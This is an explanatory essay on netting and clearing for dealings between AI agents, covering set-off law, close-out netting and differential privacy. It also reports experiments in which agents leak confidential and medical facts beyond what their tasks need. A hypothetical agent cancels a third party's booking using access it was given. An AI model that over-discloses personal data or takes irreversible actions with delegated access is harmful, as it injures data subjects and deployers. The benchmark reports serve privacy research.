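# Exposures between AI agents that cannot be netted or offset

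## What does a clearing house cancel when it nets?

Netting replaces obligations that run in opposite directions with the difference between them. If one bank owes another €100 and the second owes the first €70, a single payment of €30 settles both debts. A clearing house, or central counterparty, extends netting to a whole market by stepping between the two sides of every trade and guaranteeing performance to both. Many bond and derivatives markets rely on clearing houses, and in 2026 several groups proposed something similar for dealings between AI agents. Some of what agents owe each other is money, which nets as bank debts do. But agents also leak data, take irreversible actions, damage reputations and make promises about their behaviour, and it is far from obvious that any of these can cancel another.

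*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes agentic AI as software that senses its surroundings, sets goals and carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. One example is a system that monitors a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges a refill. If the supplier also uses an agent, the two agents agree on the sale. Each acts for a deployer, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does, so any debt the agents incur is between their deployers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that tying an agent's actions to a specific person or legal entity helps to establish trust. Netting also requires this tie, because a clearing house has to know who owes whom before it can offset the debts.

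An exposure is what one party could lose because of what another party does or fails to do. A propane supplier that delivers before being paid has an exposure equal to the unpaid bill.

### From two debts to a whole market

*Report on Netting Schemes* (1989), which experts from the Group of Ten central banks wrote for the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes position netting from binding netting. In position netting, two banks send one payment for the difference between their debts as a convenience, but each stays legally liable for the full amount it owes. A binding netting agreement cancels the old contracts and replaces them with a single contract for the balance.

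The two kinds of agreement look the same until a bank fails. Suppose one bank owes its partner €100, the partner owes it €70, and the first bank fails. Under a binding agreement, the partner stands to lose €30. Under position netting, the liquidator may collect the full €70 and leave the partner to claim its €100 with the other creditors, unless the law of set-off lets the partner deduct what it owes from what it is owed. The BIS experts warned that banks would mistake the net figure for their true exposure and carry very large gross exposures without noticing. Close-out netting takes effect only on a default. It then ends all the contracts it covers, values each in money and combines the values into one payment.

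The netting described so far is bilateral, between the same two parties. Multilateral netting involves three or more parties and can cancel debts that no pair could cancel alone. Aronoff, Townsend and Virza (2026) give about the smallest possible example in *TradeMech*, where i owes j $1 and j owes k $1. No two of them owe each other, but j would only pass i's dollar on to k.

A clearing house removes j by novation, which replaces a contract between two parties with two contracts, one between each party and the clearing house. The first debt, from i to j, becomes a debt from i to the clearing house and another from the clearing house to j. The second, from j to k, becomes a debt from j to the clearing house and another from the clearing house to k. Now j and the clearing house owe each other $1, and these debts cancel, leaving i's debt to the clearing house and the clearing house's debt to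 k.

Derivatives dealers often reach a similar result without novation, through trade compression. The parties cancel both contracts and write a new one under which i owes k directly. Both methods leave the net payments unchanged but shift the risk, because k chose to deal with j and now depends on the clearing house after novation, or on i after compression.

### Four firms and 45 units of debt

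*Compressing over-the-counter markets* (D'Errico and Roukny, 2018) illustrates netting with four firms that trade the same asset directly with one another. Firm i owes j 5, j owes k 10, k owes i 20, and k owes l 10. The market's gross obligations are the sum of these debts, 45.

A firm's gross position is everything it owes plus everything others owe it. Its net position is what it owes minus what others owe it. A firm with a positive net position must pay the difference, and a firm with a negative one will receive it.

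| Firm | Owes others | Others owe it | Gross position | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 5 | 20 | 25 | −15 |
| j | 10 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| k | 30 | 10 | 40 | +20 |
| l | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The net positions add up to zero, as they must in a closed market, where every debt is somebody else's claim.

Three of the debts form a loop, from i to j, from j to k and from k back to i. The smallest debt in the loop is 5, so 5 units would go round the loop and return to where they started. Cancelling 5 from each of the three debts eliminates the debt from i to j. Now j owes k 5, k owes i 15, and k still owes l 10, for a total of 30. The total has fallen by the smallest debt times the number of links in the loop, 5 × 3 = 15. No firm has gained a new debtor or creditor, which is why D'Errico and Roukny call this kind of compression conservative. Fleischman and Buchman (2026), in *Deepening the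 Secondary Market*, base a clearing protocol on cancelling loops for much the same reason, since it needs no novation and leaves everyone's trading partners unchanged.

The total can go lower than 30. On balance j must part with 5 and k with 20, while i must receive 15 and l 10. No set of debts smaller than 25 can carry 25 units from the payers to the receivers. D'Errico and Roukny prove the general rule, that the minimum is half the sum of the net positions with their signs dropped:

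minimum = ½ × (15 + 5 + 20 + 10) = 25

The excess of a market is its gross obligations minus this minimum, here 45 − 25 = 20. Cancelling the loop removed 15 of the 20. Removing the last 5 requires a new debt, because j owes money only to k, and k would pass it on. In one solution, j pays 5 to i, and k pays 10 to i and 10 to l. With a clearing house, j pays in 5 and k pays in 20, and the clearing house pays out 15 to i and 10 to l.

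The net positions are the same whether the firms' debts total 45, 30 or 25. In each case, firm i is owed 15 on net and k owes 20. Netting changes how many payments the firms must make and how much is at risk in each. Before the loop cancels, i could lose 20 if k failed and would still owe j 5; afterwards, i could lose 15. Firm l's exposure stays the same because l owes nobody and so has no debt to subtract from its claim of 10. The BIS experts noted that participants in that situation keep the same credit exposure under multilateral netting.

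Netting also depends on timing. If i had paid its 5 to j the day before, the loop would be broken and j would keep the 5. A clearing house can still reduce the future payments needed to settle the remaining debts, but it cannot reverse a payment already made, and it does not compensate for a loss that has already happened.

### What the method needs

D'Errico and Roukny could add and subtract the four debts because they assumed the debts were fungible, or interchangeable. In their model, this means that all the contracts have the same payoff from the participants' point of view. Without that assumption, the figures 45, 30 and 25 would be meaningless. If i owed j five tonnes of wheat and j owed k ten hours of legal advice, nobody could subtract 5 from both debts. Aronoff and colleagues similarly limit their mechanism to markets in which people trade one or two homogeneous, fungible objects.

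The contracts must also be contingent, with payments still due in the future, and there must be intermediation, meaning that at least one firm both owes and holds claims of the same kind at the same time. In the example, i, j and k all do. A market in which some firms only buy and the others only sell has no excess, since every firm's gross position equals its net position. Someone must also be able to see all the debts. Firm i knows what it owes j and what k owes it, but it may not know that j owes k, so firms that will not show one another their books need a third party to find the loops. Finally, the firms must accept the changes. A dealer that values its link with a customer can refuse to let anyone replace that contract.

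Where these conditions hold, the savings are large. D'Errico and Roukny studied credit default swaps, contracts under which a seller compensates a buyer if a named borrower defaults. Their data covered every such trade with at least one party based in the European Union, in 19 monthly snapshots from October 2014 to April 2016, and they concentrated on 100 heavily traded borrowers. About 75% of the gross notional, the face amount of the contracts, was excess. In October 2014, the excess was roughly €298 billion out of €388 billion. The share ranged from about 40% to about 91% across borrowers. Bilateral netting would have removed around half of the excess on average, and conservative multilateral compression around 84%.

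Those percentages measure redundant contracts, not how much anyone would lose in a crisis. *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs* (Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which compression makes the spread of defaults worse under some conditions, so a smaller web of debts is not necessarily safer.

D'Errico and Roukny treated each borrower as a separate market and counted only its most traded maturity. Protection against one government's default therefore never offset protection against another's, although both were credit default swaps priced in money. The 75% comes from nearly identical contracts, and from dealers who bought and sold them all day. About 80% of the notional was between dealers.

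### Clearing for agents in 2026

*Decentralized Multilateral Netting Engine for High Frequency Autonomous-Agent Transactions* (Tripathi and Agrawal, 2026) contains the proposal closest to the four-firm example. Agents sign IOUs to one another. The engine checks the signatures, builds a graph of who owes whom, searches it for circular debts and computes a net amount for each agent. It then passes these amounts to an outside payment system.

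O'Grady and Policharla (2026), in *Bajillion*, address a different problem, the payments of a fraction of a cent that agents would make to the websites and services they use. An operator countersigns each payment request and posts only the net effect on a blockchain at the end of a period called an epoch. They expect millions of agents to pay a few thousand service providers. If the agents only buy and the providers only sell, D'Errico and Roukny's result implies that there is no excess to cancel. Most of the saving would then come from bundling, which could turn a thousand tiny payments from one agent to one provider into a single entry. Bundling needs fungible units as much as cancelling does, but it only adds payments together, so a large reduction in postings under such a scheme would not show that agents' obligations offset each other.

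Other proposals borrow the term "clearing" or the idea of a clearing house for purposes other than netting. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's *RAILS* (2026), "clearing" means deciding whether an agent met its obligation. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the Agentic Risk Standard in April. According to Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026), it offers escrow, collateral and underwriting as an equivalent of what clearing houses do in finance.

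In their commentary *The 19th century banking problem that AI hasn't solved yet*, Savarese and Niles (2026), two executives at the software company Salesforce, take the London Bankers' Clearing House of 1832 as their model. They focus more on its discipline than its arithmetic. Banks could not take part anonymously, and the others stopped dealing with any bank that broke the rules. They also note that a £500 debt between London banks needed no interpretation, whereas two agents that run the same negotiation twice may get different results.

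That difference does little to hinder netting as long as the result is a sum of money. Once an agent has bound its deployer to pay €500, how it arrived at the figure no longer matters to the clearing house. Prices, usage fees, invoices, agreed refunds and fixed penalties for lateness are all debts of this kind, and netting them does not require a derivatives market. Fleischman and Buchman point to Slovenia, where firms have netted everyday trade debts against one another nationwide for decades. Monetary debts from agent commerce could be netted in the same way.

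### The heat-pump order

Savarese and Niles expect manufacturers' agents to negotiate delivery schedules with the agents of logistics firms, and they ask how both sides can be honest about capacity without revealing competitive secrets. A hypothetical order between such agents would include a good deal besides money.

A heat pump manufacturer and a haulier each run an agent. The agents agree that the haulier will deliver 300 heat pumps to 300 households and the manufacturer will pay €12,000 at the end of the month. The haulier already owes the manufacturer €2,000, due the same day, as a refund for a late delivery.

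To plan the routes, the manufacturer's agent sends the names, addresses and telephone numbers of the 300 householders. They are the data subjects, the people the data is about, and they have no part in the negotiation. The haulier's agent sends its depot's free capacity for the next three months, which rival hauliers would like to see. It then uses access the manufacturer has given it to cancel the manufacturer's standing booking with a second haulier, who sells the space to someone else within the hour. The haulier's agent also promises to delete the household list thirty days after the last delivery, and the manufacturer's agent promises not to use the capacity figures in bargaining with other hauliers.

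A clearing house could replace the two debts with one payment of €10,000 from the manufacturer. Nobody has put an amount or a currency on the household list, the capacity figures, the cancelled booking or the two promises.

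## What must two obligations share before one can cancel the other?

The manufacturer in the heat-pump order can subtract the haulier's €2,000 from its own €12,000 without a clearing house. Most legal systems allow set-off, in which a debtor discharges a debt by deducting what the creditor owes in return. Zimmermann (2012), in *Set-Off*, found little dispute across Europe about when set-off is available.

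*Chapter 8* of UNIDROIT's Principles of International Commercial Contracts sets out the conditions for set-off, the cancelling of one obligation against another. UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental institute, and its Principles are model rules that parties can choose to govern their contract. Article 8.1 applies when two parties owe each other money or other performances of the same kind. The party declaring the set-off must be entitled to perform its own obligation at that time. The other party's obligation must be due, and its existence and amount must be certain.

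### Who owes whom, how much and when

The parties must owe each other in the same capacity. For example, if company A sells machinery to company B for ¥600,000, and B sells products worth ¥500,000 to A's wholly owned subsidiary, company C, B must still pay A the full ¥600,000, because C is a separate legal entity and A owes B nothing. Similarly, a trustee cannot pay a personal debt with money that somebody owes the trust. Deployers of agents could easily overlook this rule. If a firm runs one agent for itself and another as trustee for its clients, it cannot offset amounts owed through one agent against amounts owed through the other, even if both agents run on the same software.

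The amount must also be fixed. If A sells B a yacht for €300,000 and owes B damages for a tort (a civil wrong outside contract), set-off is not available while the amount of damages is unsettled, even if nobody disputes the harm. The rule is looser when both obligations arise from the same contract. If a carrier charges 35,000 roubles to transport turkeys and a hundred of them die through its admitted fault, the owner may set off the loss against the charge before anyone has fixed the exact figure.

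In the heat-pump order, the haulier has agreed to the €2,000 refund. If it had disputed the amount, and the late delivery had taken place under an earlier contract, the manufacturer would have had to pay the full €12,000 and pursue the refund separately.

Only the debt owed to the party declaring set-off must be due. A buyer who must pay for wine by 30 October can declare set-off on 10 October if the seller owes it a debt that is already due, because the seller would have to accept early payment anyway. The buyer could not use a debt that the seller need not pay until November. Set-off takes effect when the declaring party gives notice, not retroactively, so a payment made before the notice stands even if the payer could have set off a debt against it.

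### Oil, wine and portraits

Deciding whether two obligations are of the same kind takes more judgement. Berger (2005), in *Set-Off*, explains that set-off is meant to avoid a needless exchange, which makes sense only when a common standard applies to both performances. An obligation to deliver grain can cancel an obligation to deliver the same grain, but not an obligation to pay money.

UNIDROIT applies this standard broadly to crude oil. In its example, an oil producer must deliver 1,500 tonnes a month to a customer by pipeline, and the customer must move 1,000 tonnes a week by road. The oil comes from different places and is not identical, but both lots could be used in the same way. So if the two companies owe each other some quantity of oil, one obligation can cancel the other.

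"Same kind" is a broader category than "fungible". In *Set-Off*, a report for UNIDROIT's drafting group, Jauffret-Spinosi (2001) called two things fungible if each can replace the other without harm. She thought it desirable to require fungibility, because set-off should leave the parties where two actual payments would have. The final article uses the looser term "same kind". According to the official comment, wines from the same vineyard but different years may be of the same kind without being fungible.

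Cancelling two debts for goods of different quality can cost one party money. If one merchant owes another a hundred bottles from a good year and is owed a hundred from a poor year, cancelling the debts hurts the merchant who was owed the better wine. Two merchants who know their wine can accept that loss or agree on a correction. In a loop of twenty firms, the loss might fall on a firm that never saw either vintage, which is a reason for netting algorithms to require strict fungibility.

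Two obligations can be equal in value without being of the same kind. In UNIDROIT's example, one shareholder in a company holds ordinary shares and another holds redeemable preferred shares. They cannot use set-off, even though an earlier contract allowed payment in shares of equal value. The UNIDROIT comment allows cash to be set off against easily convertible securities, unless the parties have agreed on payment in one or the other. Berger doubts this would work in practice because the two obligations are so different. English law avoids the problem by limiting set-off to claims for money, so the oil companies could not use set-off under English law.

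Obligations of a personal nature are never eligible, even if only one of the two is personal. UNIDROIT does not define the term, but comparison with the oil example suggests the reason. If two painters promise to paint each other's portraits and the obligations cancel, neither gets the portrait they wanted by the other painter. The oil companies lose nothing comparable, because it makes no difference to them whose oil they use. A promise about how an agent will behave may be more like the portrait than the oil.

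### Debts that the debtor must actually pay

Two debts can meet all these conditions and still not cancel if the law requires actual payment. For example, Section 393 of the German Civil Code prohibits set-off against a claim that arises from an intentional tort (Lexmea, *§ 393 BGB*).

The prohibition binds only the wrongdoer. Suppose the haulier deliberately wrecks €5,000 worth of heat pumps while the manufacturer owes it €12,000 for carriage. The haulier may not use its carriage claim to avoid paying the €5,000, but the manufacturer may deduct the €5,000 from its bill, because it is setting off against a claim for carriage rather than a tort claim. Section 393 does not cover careless damage or an ordinary breach of contract. It also does not mention software, so if an agent caused harm while pursuing a goal, a court would first have to decide whether its deployer had acted intentionally.

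Trans-Lex's *No. III.1* (2016), an entry in a database of transnational commercial law, gives the rationale that an intentional wrongdoer must pay in cash. European legal systems commonly also prohibit set-off against claims that creditors cannot seize. Jauffret-Spinosi explains this second prohibition on humanitarian grounds, since a person should not lose the minimum needed to live on. Without it, for example, an employer could wipe out a worker's protected wages by deducting an old loan. In Germany, both prohibitions still apply after insolvency proceedings begin, according to Mondaq's *The Right of Set-Off in Insolvency Proceedings*.

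Zimmermann notes that two sets of European model rules include these prohibitions, but UNIDROIT's contract principles have no equivalent. A deployer who read only Article 8.1 of UNIDROIT's principles would therefore miss the prohibitions.

### How close-out netting gets round timing and kind

Financial firms owe each other many obligations that are not yet due and not of the same kind, so they rely on close-out netting. For example, a bank and a metals dealer might have two contracts. In June, the dealer must deliver 100 ounces of gold to the bank at a fixed price. In September, the bank must sell the dealer $1 million for euros at a fixed rate. If the dealer becomes insolvent in March, ordinary set-off is impossible because neither contract is due and gold is not of the same kind as dollars.

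UNIDROIT's *Principles on the Operation of Close-Out Netting Provisions* breaks the process into four steps, which firms may combine or reorder:

1. **Termination.** The bank ends both contracts, so it will receive no gold and deliver no dollars.
2. **Acceleration.** The parties' obligations become due at once, instead of in June and September.
3. **Valuation.** The bank works out what each contract was worth. Gold now costs €250 an ounce more than the agreed price, so the gold contract was worth €25,000 to the bank. The dollar has risen by 1.8 cents against the euro, so the currency contract was worth €18,000 to the dealer.
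4. **Aggregation.** The bank subtracts one value from the other, and the dealer owes it €25,000 − €18,000 = €7,000.

The bank still has to claim the €7,000 from the insolvent dealer and, without collateral, may recover only part of it. Without close-out netting, the bank might have lost €18,000 on the dollars and still had to claim the whole €25,000.

Close-out netting first values the dollar and gold contracts in euros. Aggregating those values is then much the same as set-off. Close-out netting thus meets the requirement of sameness by changing the obligations. It works only for obligations that somebody can value in money, and whether anyone can do that for a data leak or a damaged reputation is a separate question.

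Some rights cannot be netted even though they have a price. If the dealer had pledged a painting to the bank as security, the bank would have a right over the painting itself, and UNIDROIT does not allow such a property right to be netted against a claim for money. The bank would have to sell the painting and use the proceeds to pay off the net amount.

### Which contracts qualify

UNIDROIT accepts that close-out netting could, as a matter of legal mechanics, cover any mutual contracts with a value in money. Its Principles ask states to protect a much shorter list, because netting lets one creditor recover more than others when a debtor fails. The list consists of:

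- derivatives of a type that people regularly trade;
- repurchase agreements and loans of securities;
- contracts to buy, sell or deliver securities, money market instruments, fund units, currency or precious metals;
- collateral arrangements that transfer ownership, if they relate to other contracts on the list;
- guarantees of these obligations, and net sums from earlier close-outs.

At least one of the parties must be a public authority or a qualifying financial market participant, such as a bank, an insurer or a supervised clearing house. People acting mainly for personal, family or household purposes are not eligible.

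UNIDROIT justifies special treatment for these contracts by saying that the parties manage them as a single relationship, that their values can change quickly, and that one firm's failure could bring down others. Obligations that qualify for set-off may not qualify for netting. For example, two companies may be able to set off deliveries of crude oil under Article 8.1, but the netting list includes oil futures and not contracts for immediate delivery of oil. The list is a minimum, and a state may extend it to other contracts and parties.

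The heat-pump order is outside that minimum because a haulier and a manufacturer are not normally financial market participants, and carrying heat pumps is not on the list. Their two debts can still cancel through ordinary set-off, which does not require a bank or a derivative.

### The same limit in an algorithm

Two obligations must be for the same thing to cancel, even when a computer does the netting. The netting mechanism TradeMech works on contracts that exchange one object, T, for another, M, such as a bond for money, and it nets only T.

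In the example market that Aronoff and colleagues use, h sells i 5 units of T at 5.25 M each, and i sells j 5 units at 6.55 M each. Firm i would only pass the units along, so under the replacement contract h supplies 5 units and j receives them. The original prices determine the payments:

- j pays 5 × 6.55 = 32.75 M.
- h receives 5 × 5.25 = 26.25 M.
- i receives the difference, 6.50 M, which is its profit on the two trades.

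The difference in price does not prevent cancellation, because the units i was going to receive were equivalent to the units it was going to send. The mechanism also balances deliveries of T and payments of M separately, and never subtracts bonds from money. It could do that only after pricing the bonds, as the bank did in the close-out.

TradeMech also requires each firm to lock whatever it has to send in escrow before the netting takes effect. If a firm does not, the mechanism restores that part of the trade as a contract between the original two parties and nets the rest again. Escrow suits bonds and money because a third party can hold them and then release them.

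### What an agreement can change

Many of the conditions in Article 8.1 apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. UNIDROIT's comment allows parties to achieve the effect of set-off by agreement even when the conditions are not met, and the agreement can include more than two parties. Berger finds that businesses use such agreements mainly when a claim is not yet due or its amount is uncertain.

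An agreement between two firms may not survive the insolvency of one of them. In 1975, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered a clearing house through which airlines settled what they owed one another, after one of them, British Eagle, had gone into liquidation. As Lord Collins recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011), a bare majority held that the arrangement did not bind the liquidator for debts outstanding when the liquidation began. The airlines could not contract out of the rule that unsecured creditors share an insolvent company's assets in proportion to their claims.

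The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which ran the clearing house, then rewrote its rules so that the airlines no longer owed one another anything and each dealt only with IATA. After the airline Ansett failed, a majority of the High Court of Australia upheld the new rules in 2008. The rules changed who owed whom but left the airlines' business much the same. Novation matters legally because it also changes who owes whom, turning a web of debts into pairs that UNIDROIT's netting principles treat as ordinary two-party relationships. If a netting engine for agents relied on agreement alone, it could run into the British Eagle problem with any debts still open when a deployer failed.

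American bankruptcy law is just as strict in requiring that the same two parties owe each other. McKesson, a drug distributor, owed money to the bankrupt company Orexigen, which owed money to a McKesson affiliate. A contract allowed McKesson to set one debt against the other. Faegre Drinker (2021), a law firm, reports that a federal appeals court rejected this because a contract among several parties cannot make their debts mutual.

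Under Trans-Lex, each party must also have authority to dispose of the claim it sets off. The manufacturer and the haulier may forgive each other's breaches of the heat-pump contract, but that does not let them forgive a wrong to one of the 300 householders, because that claim belongs to the householder.

Agreeing to cancel two obligations does not give them a common unit of measurement either. A painter and a lawyer may release each other from a promised portrait and ten hours of legal advice, trading one release for the other because each thinks the trade is worth making. If the lawyer owed twenty hours instead, they could not calculate what remained without first agreeing how many hours the portrait was worth.

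### Five tests

These rules and calculations yield five tests for any pair of obligations, including those between agents.

| Test | Question | Required by law? | Required by the arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parties | Do the same two parties owe each other, in the same capacity? | Yes | No |
| Same kind | Can one performance stand in for the other? | Yes, though similar use may be enough | Yes, unit for unit |
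| Not yet performed | Is each obligation still outstanding? | Yes | Yes |
| Ascertainable amount | Can somebody put a definite figure on each? | Yes, with some leeway within one contract | Yes |
| No rule against cancelling | Does the law leave these obligations free to cancel? | Yes | No |

The requirement that both obligations be between the same two parties is purely legal. In the four-firm market, debts cancelled around a loop even though no two firms had debts running in both directions between them. A clearing house can meet the requirement by becoming the counterparty to both sides of every trade, provided the parties agree and someone else can take over each debt.

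Under the third test, an obligation must be outstanding but need not be due, because close-out netting can bring a due date forward but cannot revive an obligation that someone has already performed. The fourth test requires only an ascertainable amount, because a valuation after default can supply a figure that did not exist before.

Obligations of different kinds, such as a portrait and ten hours of legal advice, can cancel only if somebody first converts them into a common unit, which is money in every example here. A legislature could repeal section 393 or extend the list of contracts eligible for close-out netting, but it could not remove the need for a common unit.

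## Why does one data leak not cancel another?

In the heat-pump order, the haulier needs the householders' names, addresses and phone numbers to deliver, so sending them is not a leak. But suppose the manufacturer's agent adds that one delivery is urgent because the householder is on home dialysis and cannot be without heating. The haulier's agent replies that the usual driver is away for alcohol treatment and suggests another date. Each agent has given the other firm one person's medical details, although "urgent" and "not before the 14th" would have been enough. These two leaks would cancel if they worked like debts.

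Both messages are leaks under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it, so no piece of information is private or public in itself. The householder may want her doctor, and perhaps the engineer who plans her heating, to know about the dialysis, but not a haulage company. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment, which the personnel department may know about but an agent should not mention to a colleague who only wants to arrange a meeting.

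### Two leaks and the five tests

The two medical leaks fail the same-parties test. The householder and the driver are the data subjects, so they are the ones who suffer if the details spread. Any claims therefore belong to them, not to the two firms, and neither firm owes the other anything. Novation does not help, because neither data subject agreed to deal with a clearing house. A clearing house that read both messages to compare them would also be one more recipient of the medical details.

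The leaks also differ in kind. One tonne of crude oil can replace another, but the haulier's loss of a secret about its driver does not restore the householder's secret. Even two items in the same format, such as two telephone numbers, are not interchangeable, because each is about a different person. Contextual integrity also rules out a standard unit such as "one leaked address", because the same address may be harmless in a delivery schedule and dangerous in the hands of a violent former partner.

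The test of whether an obligation is still outstanding is the hardest for a data leak to meet, because a disclosure is already complete, like the payment firm i had made to j in the four-firm market. A disclosure is also harder to put right than a payment. A recipient who returns money no longer has it, but the haulier would still have the household list after sending it back, and could copy it to any number of others.

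The amount the householder loses is also uncertain, because it depends on who eventually receives the message and what they already know about her. A court might later award damages to her and to the driver. Those awards would be ordinary money debts, but both firms would still have the leaked information.

The two leaks might pass the fifth test, which concerns legal prohibitions on set-off. Section 393 of the German Civil Code, for example, bars set-off only against claims arising from intentional wrongs, and neither firm meant its agent to leak. But the leaks still cannot be offset, because they fail the other tests.

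Some leaks harm only the firms themselves. Suppose the haulier's agent reveals more about the haulier's free capacity than the deal requires, and the manufacturer's agent reveals the highest price the manufacturer would have paid. The two firms have wronged each other, and they can agree that neither will sue. That agreement cancels their claims, but in the next negotiation the manufacturer will still know how badly the haulier needs work, and the haulier will still know how much the manufacturer can pay. If a rival haulier obtains the capacity figures, the manufacturer's own leak does not reduce the first haulier's loss. Each firm may take more care because the other could retaliate, but this deterrence does not net the losses from leaks that occur.

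### Why privacy losses add up

Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how much a release of information can reveal about one person. It is the most favourable case for netting leaks because it puts a number on each release. Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) introduces it with the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and receives regular counts of how many staff are in treatment for cancer. Suppose the count is 41 on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, and one new employee started on Tuesday. The employer can't learn anything about a particular person from either count alone, but can subtract one from the other, as if netting two debts, and learn that the new employee has cancer.

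The defence is to add random noise to each count. Let x be a dataset that includes a certain person's record, let x′ be the same dataset without it, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. The privacy loss from a particular answer y is:

loss(y) = ln( P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] )

The privacy loss compares how likely an answer is with a person's record in the dataset and without it. A procedure is ε-differentially private if this loss never exceeds ε for any answer or any person, whichever of the two datasets is the real one. At ε = 0, each answer is equally likely either way and reveals nothing about the person. At ε = 0.1, no answer is more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely under one dataset as under the other.

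Now take two answers with independent noise. The probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the logarithms add:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Under basic composition, the bound on the total privacy loss from any number of releases is the sum of their separate bounds. Steinke points out that this holds even when different organisations make the releases without coordinating.

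Suppose one householder appears in both the manufacturer's customer records and the haulier's delivery records. Each firm's agent answers ten statistical questions about its own records, adding enough noise that each answer has ε = 0.1.

- The manufacturer's ten answers have a bound of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.
- The haulier's ten answers have a bound of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.
- Anyone who sees all twenty answers has a bound of 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0.

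Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that both firms hold records on her or that neither does. The outsider could become up to 52% sure that both do after one answer, 73% sure after ten and 88% sure after twenty. Netting would give 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, which would wrongly imply that the twenty answers revealed nothing about her. The second ten answers cannot undo the first ten, because the outsider can ignore them.

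The loss from a single answer can be negative, since noise sometimes leads an observer towards the wrong conclusion. Steinke shows that the average loss is never negative, because the answers come from the real data and on average favour the truth. Noise might protect the householder once by luck, but nobody can arrange for that, so an agent cannot use it to offset an earlier leak.

Designers who use differential privacy often set a limit on total privacy loss in advance, called a privacy budget, and divide it among the releases they plan. Each release uses up part of the budget, and later releases cannot restore it in the way that an opposite trade can reduce a bank's exposure to a trading partner.

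### Slower growth and separate groups

The bound of 2.0 is a worst case that rarely occurs. In Steinke's example, which uses a common type of noise, the loss reaches its maximum only if the noise in every answer is positive. With twenty answers, the chance of that is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Advanced composition makes use of this rarity. According to *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), the bound on the loss can grow with the square root of the number of releases if one accepts a small extra probability of failure. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the theorem, which also appears in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015). For k releases with the same ε and a failure probability δ, a standard form of the bound is:

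total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Answers about the same person | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 44.5 |

For the twenty answers in the example, basic composition gives the tighter bound, so the bound remains 2.0. Advanced composition cuts the bound by more than half for 200 answers, but both terms in its formula are positive, so another release can only raise the total.

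A further rule, parallel composition, applies when the releases concern separate groups of people. Suppose the manufacturer's agent answers ten questions about customers, the haulier's agent answers ten about drivers, and nobody is in both groups. Each person then appears in only ten answers, so the bound for each is the larger of the two figures, 1.0, instead of their sum. This is the closest the theory comes to an offset, but it does not reduce anyone's exposure. A customer's bound stays at 1.0 whether the haulier's agent answers no questions or thousands.

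These calculations apply only to releases with carefully measured noise, and an agent writing an ordinary message adds none. The sentence about dialysis would never have appeared without the householder's record, so the denominator of the ratio is zero and the loss is infinite.

### What agents leak in experiments

Experiments on agents count leaks instead of calculating ε, but their results also show why subtraction would mislead. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work and ran them on five models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical task gave the agents access to 29 confidential fields but required only three, and passing on any of the others counted as a leak. Each model did each task once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker, which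 gave 4,979 usable comparisons.

Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs with two agents, compared with 43.2% with one. But the two agents' messages to each other leaked in 68.8% of runs, and 68.9% of runs had a leak in the final answer, internal messages or shared memory. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but data leaked inside the system. Anyone who checked only final answers would have concluded that adding an agent improved privacy. The cleaner answers did not make up for the internal leaks, because leaving a diagnosis out of the final answer does not remove it from a message already sent to the worker agent.

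El Yagoubi and colleagues used a strict definition of a leak. Both agents belonged to the same system, so many of these leaks reached no outsider. The rate also depends heavily on the tasks. In a smaller set of tests without any attack, between 28% and 35% of runs leaked through internal messages. When two firms' agents negotiate, however, every message goes from one firm to the other, so such a leak would reach an outsider immediately.

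Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks such as assigning work and planning a hospital discharge. They labelled each fact by whether the task required it and which colleagues were entitled to see it. Every task could be completed without a privacy violation. Even when strongly instructed to protect privacy, a single agent serving everyone passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts that were inappropriate to share. The figure was 26.4% when each person had an agent and a coordinator relayed the messages, and 19.0% when the agents wrote to one another directly.

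The dialysis message is a typical failure. In tests, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something the task required.

When the agents were given memory, the share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strong privacy instruction. Gupta and colleagues found that the agents were sending fewer messages because they could read what they needed from memory, but coworkers' agents could also read facts there that they should not have seen. The share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from between 15% and 28% to between 36% and 50%, depending on the instructions. The drop in the first share does not offset the rise in the second, because different people had now seen the data.

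### Repeated tasks and longer conversations

Agents repeat the same kinds of task, and each repetition is another chance to leak data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AgentCIScope, with 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They ran each task five times on 12 combinations of a current model and the software that runs it as an agent. The table shows five of the 12 combinations.

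| Agent software and model | Tasks with a leak in the first run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
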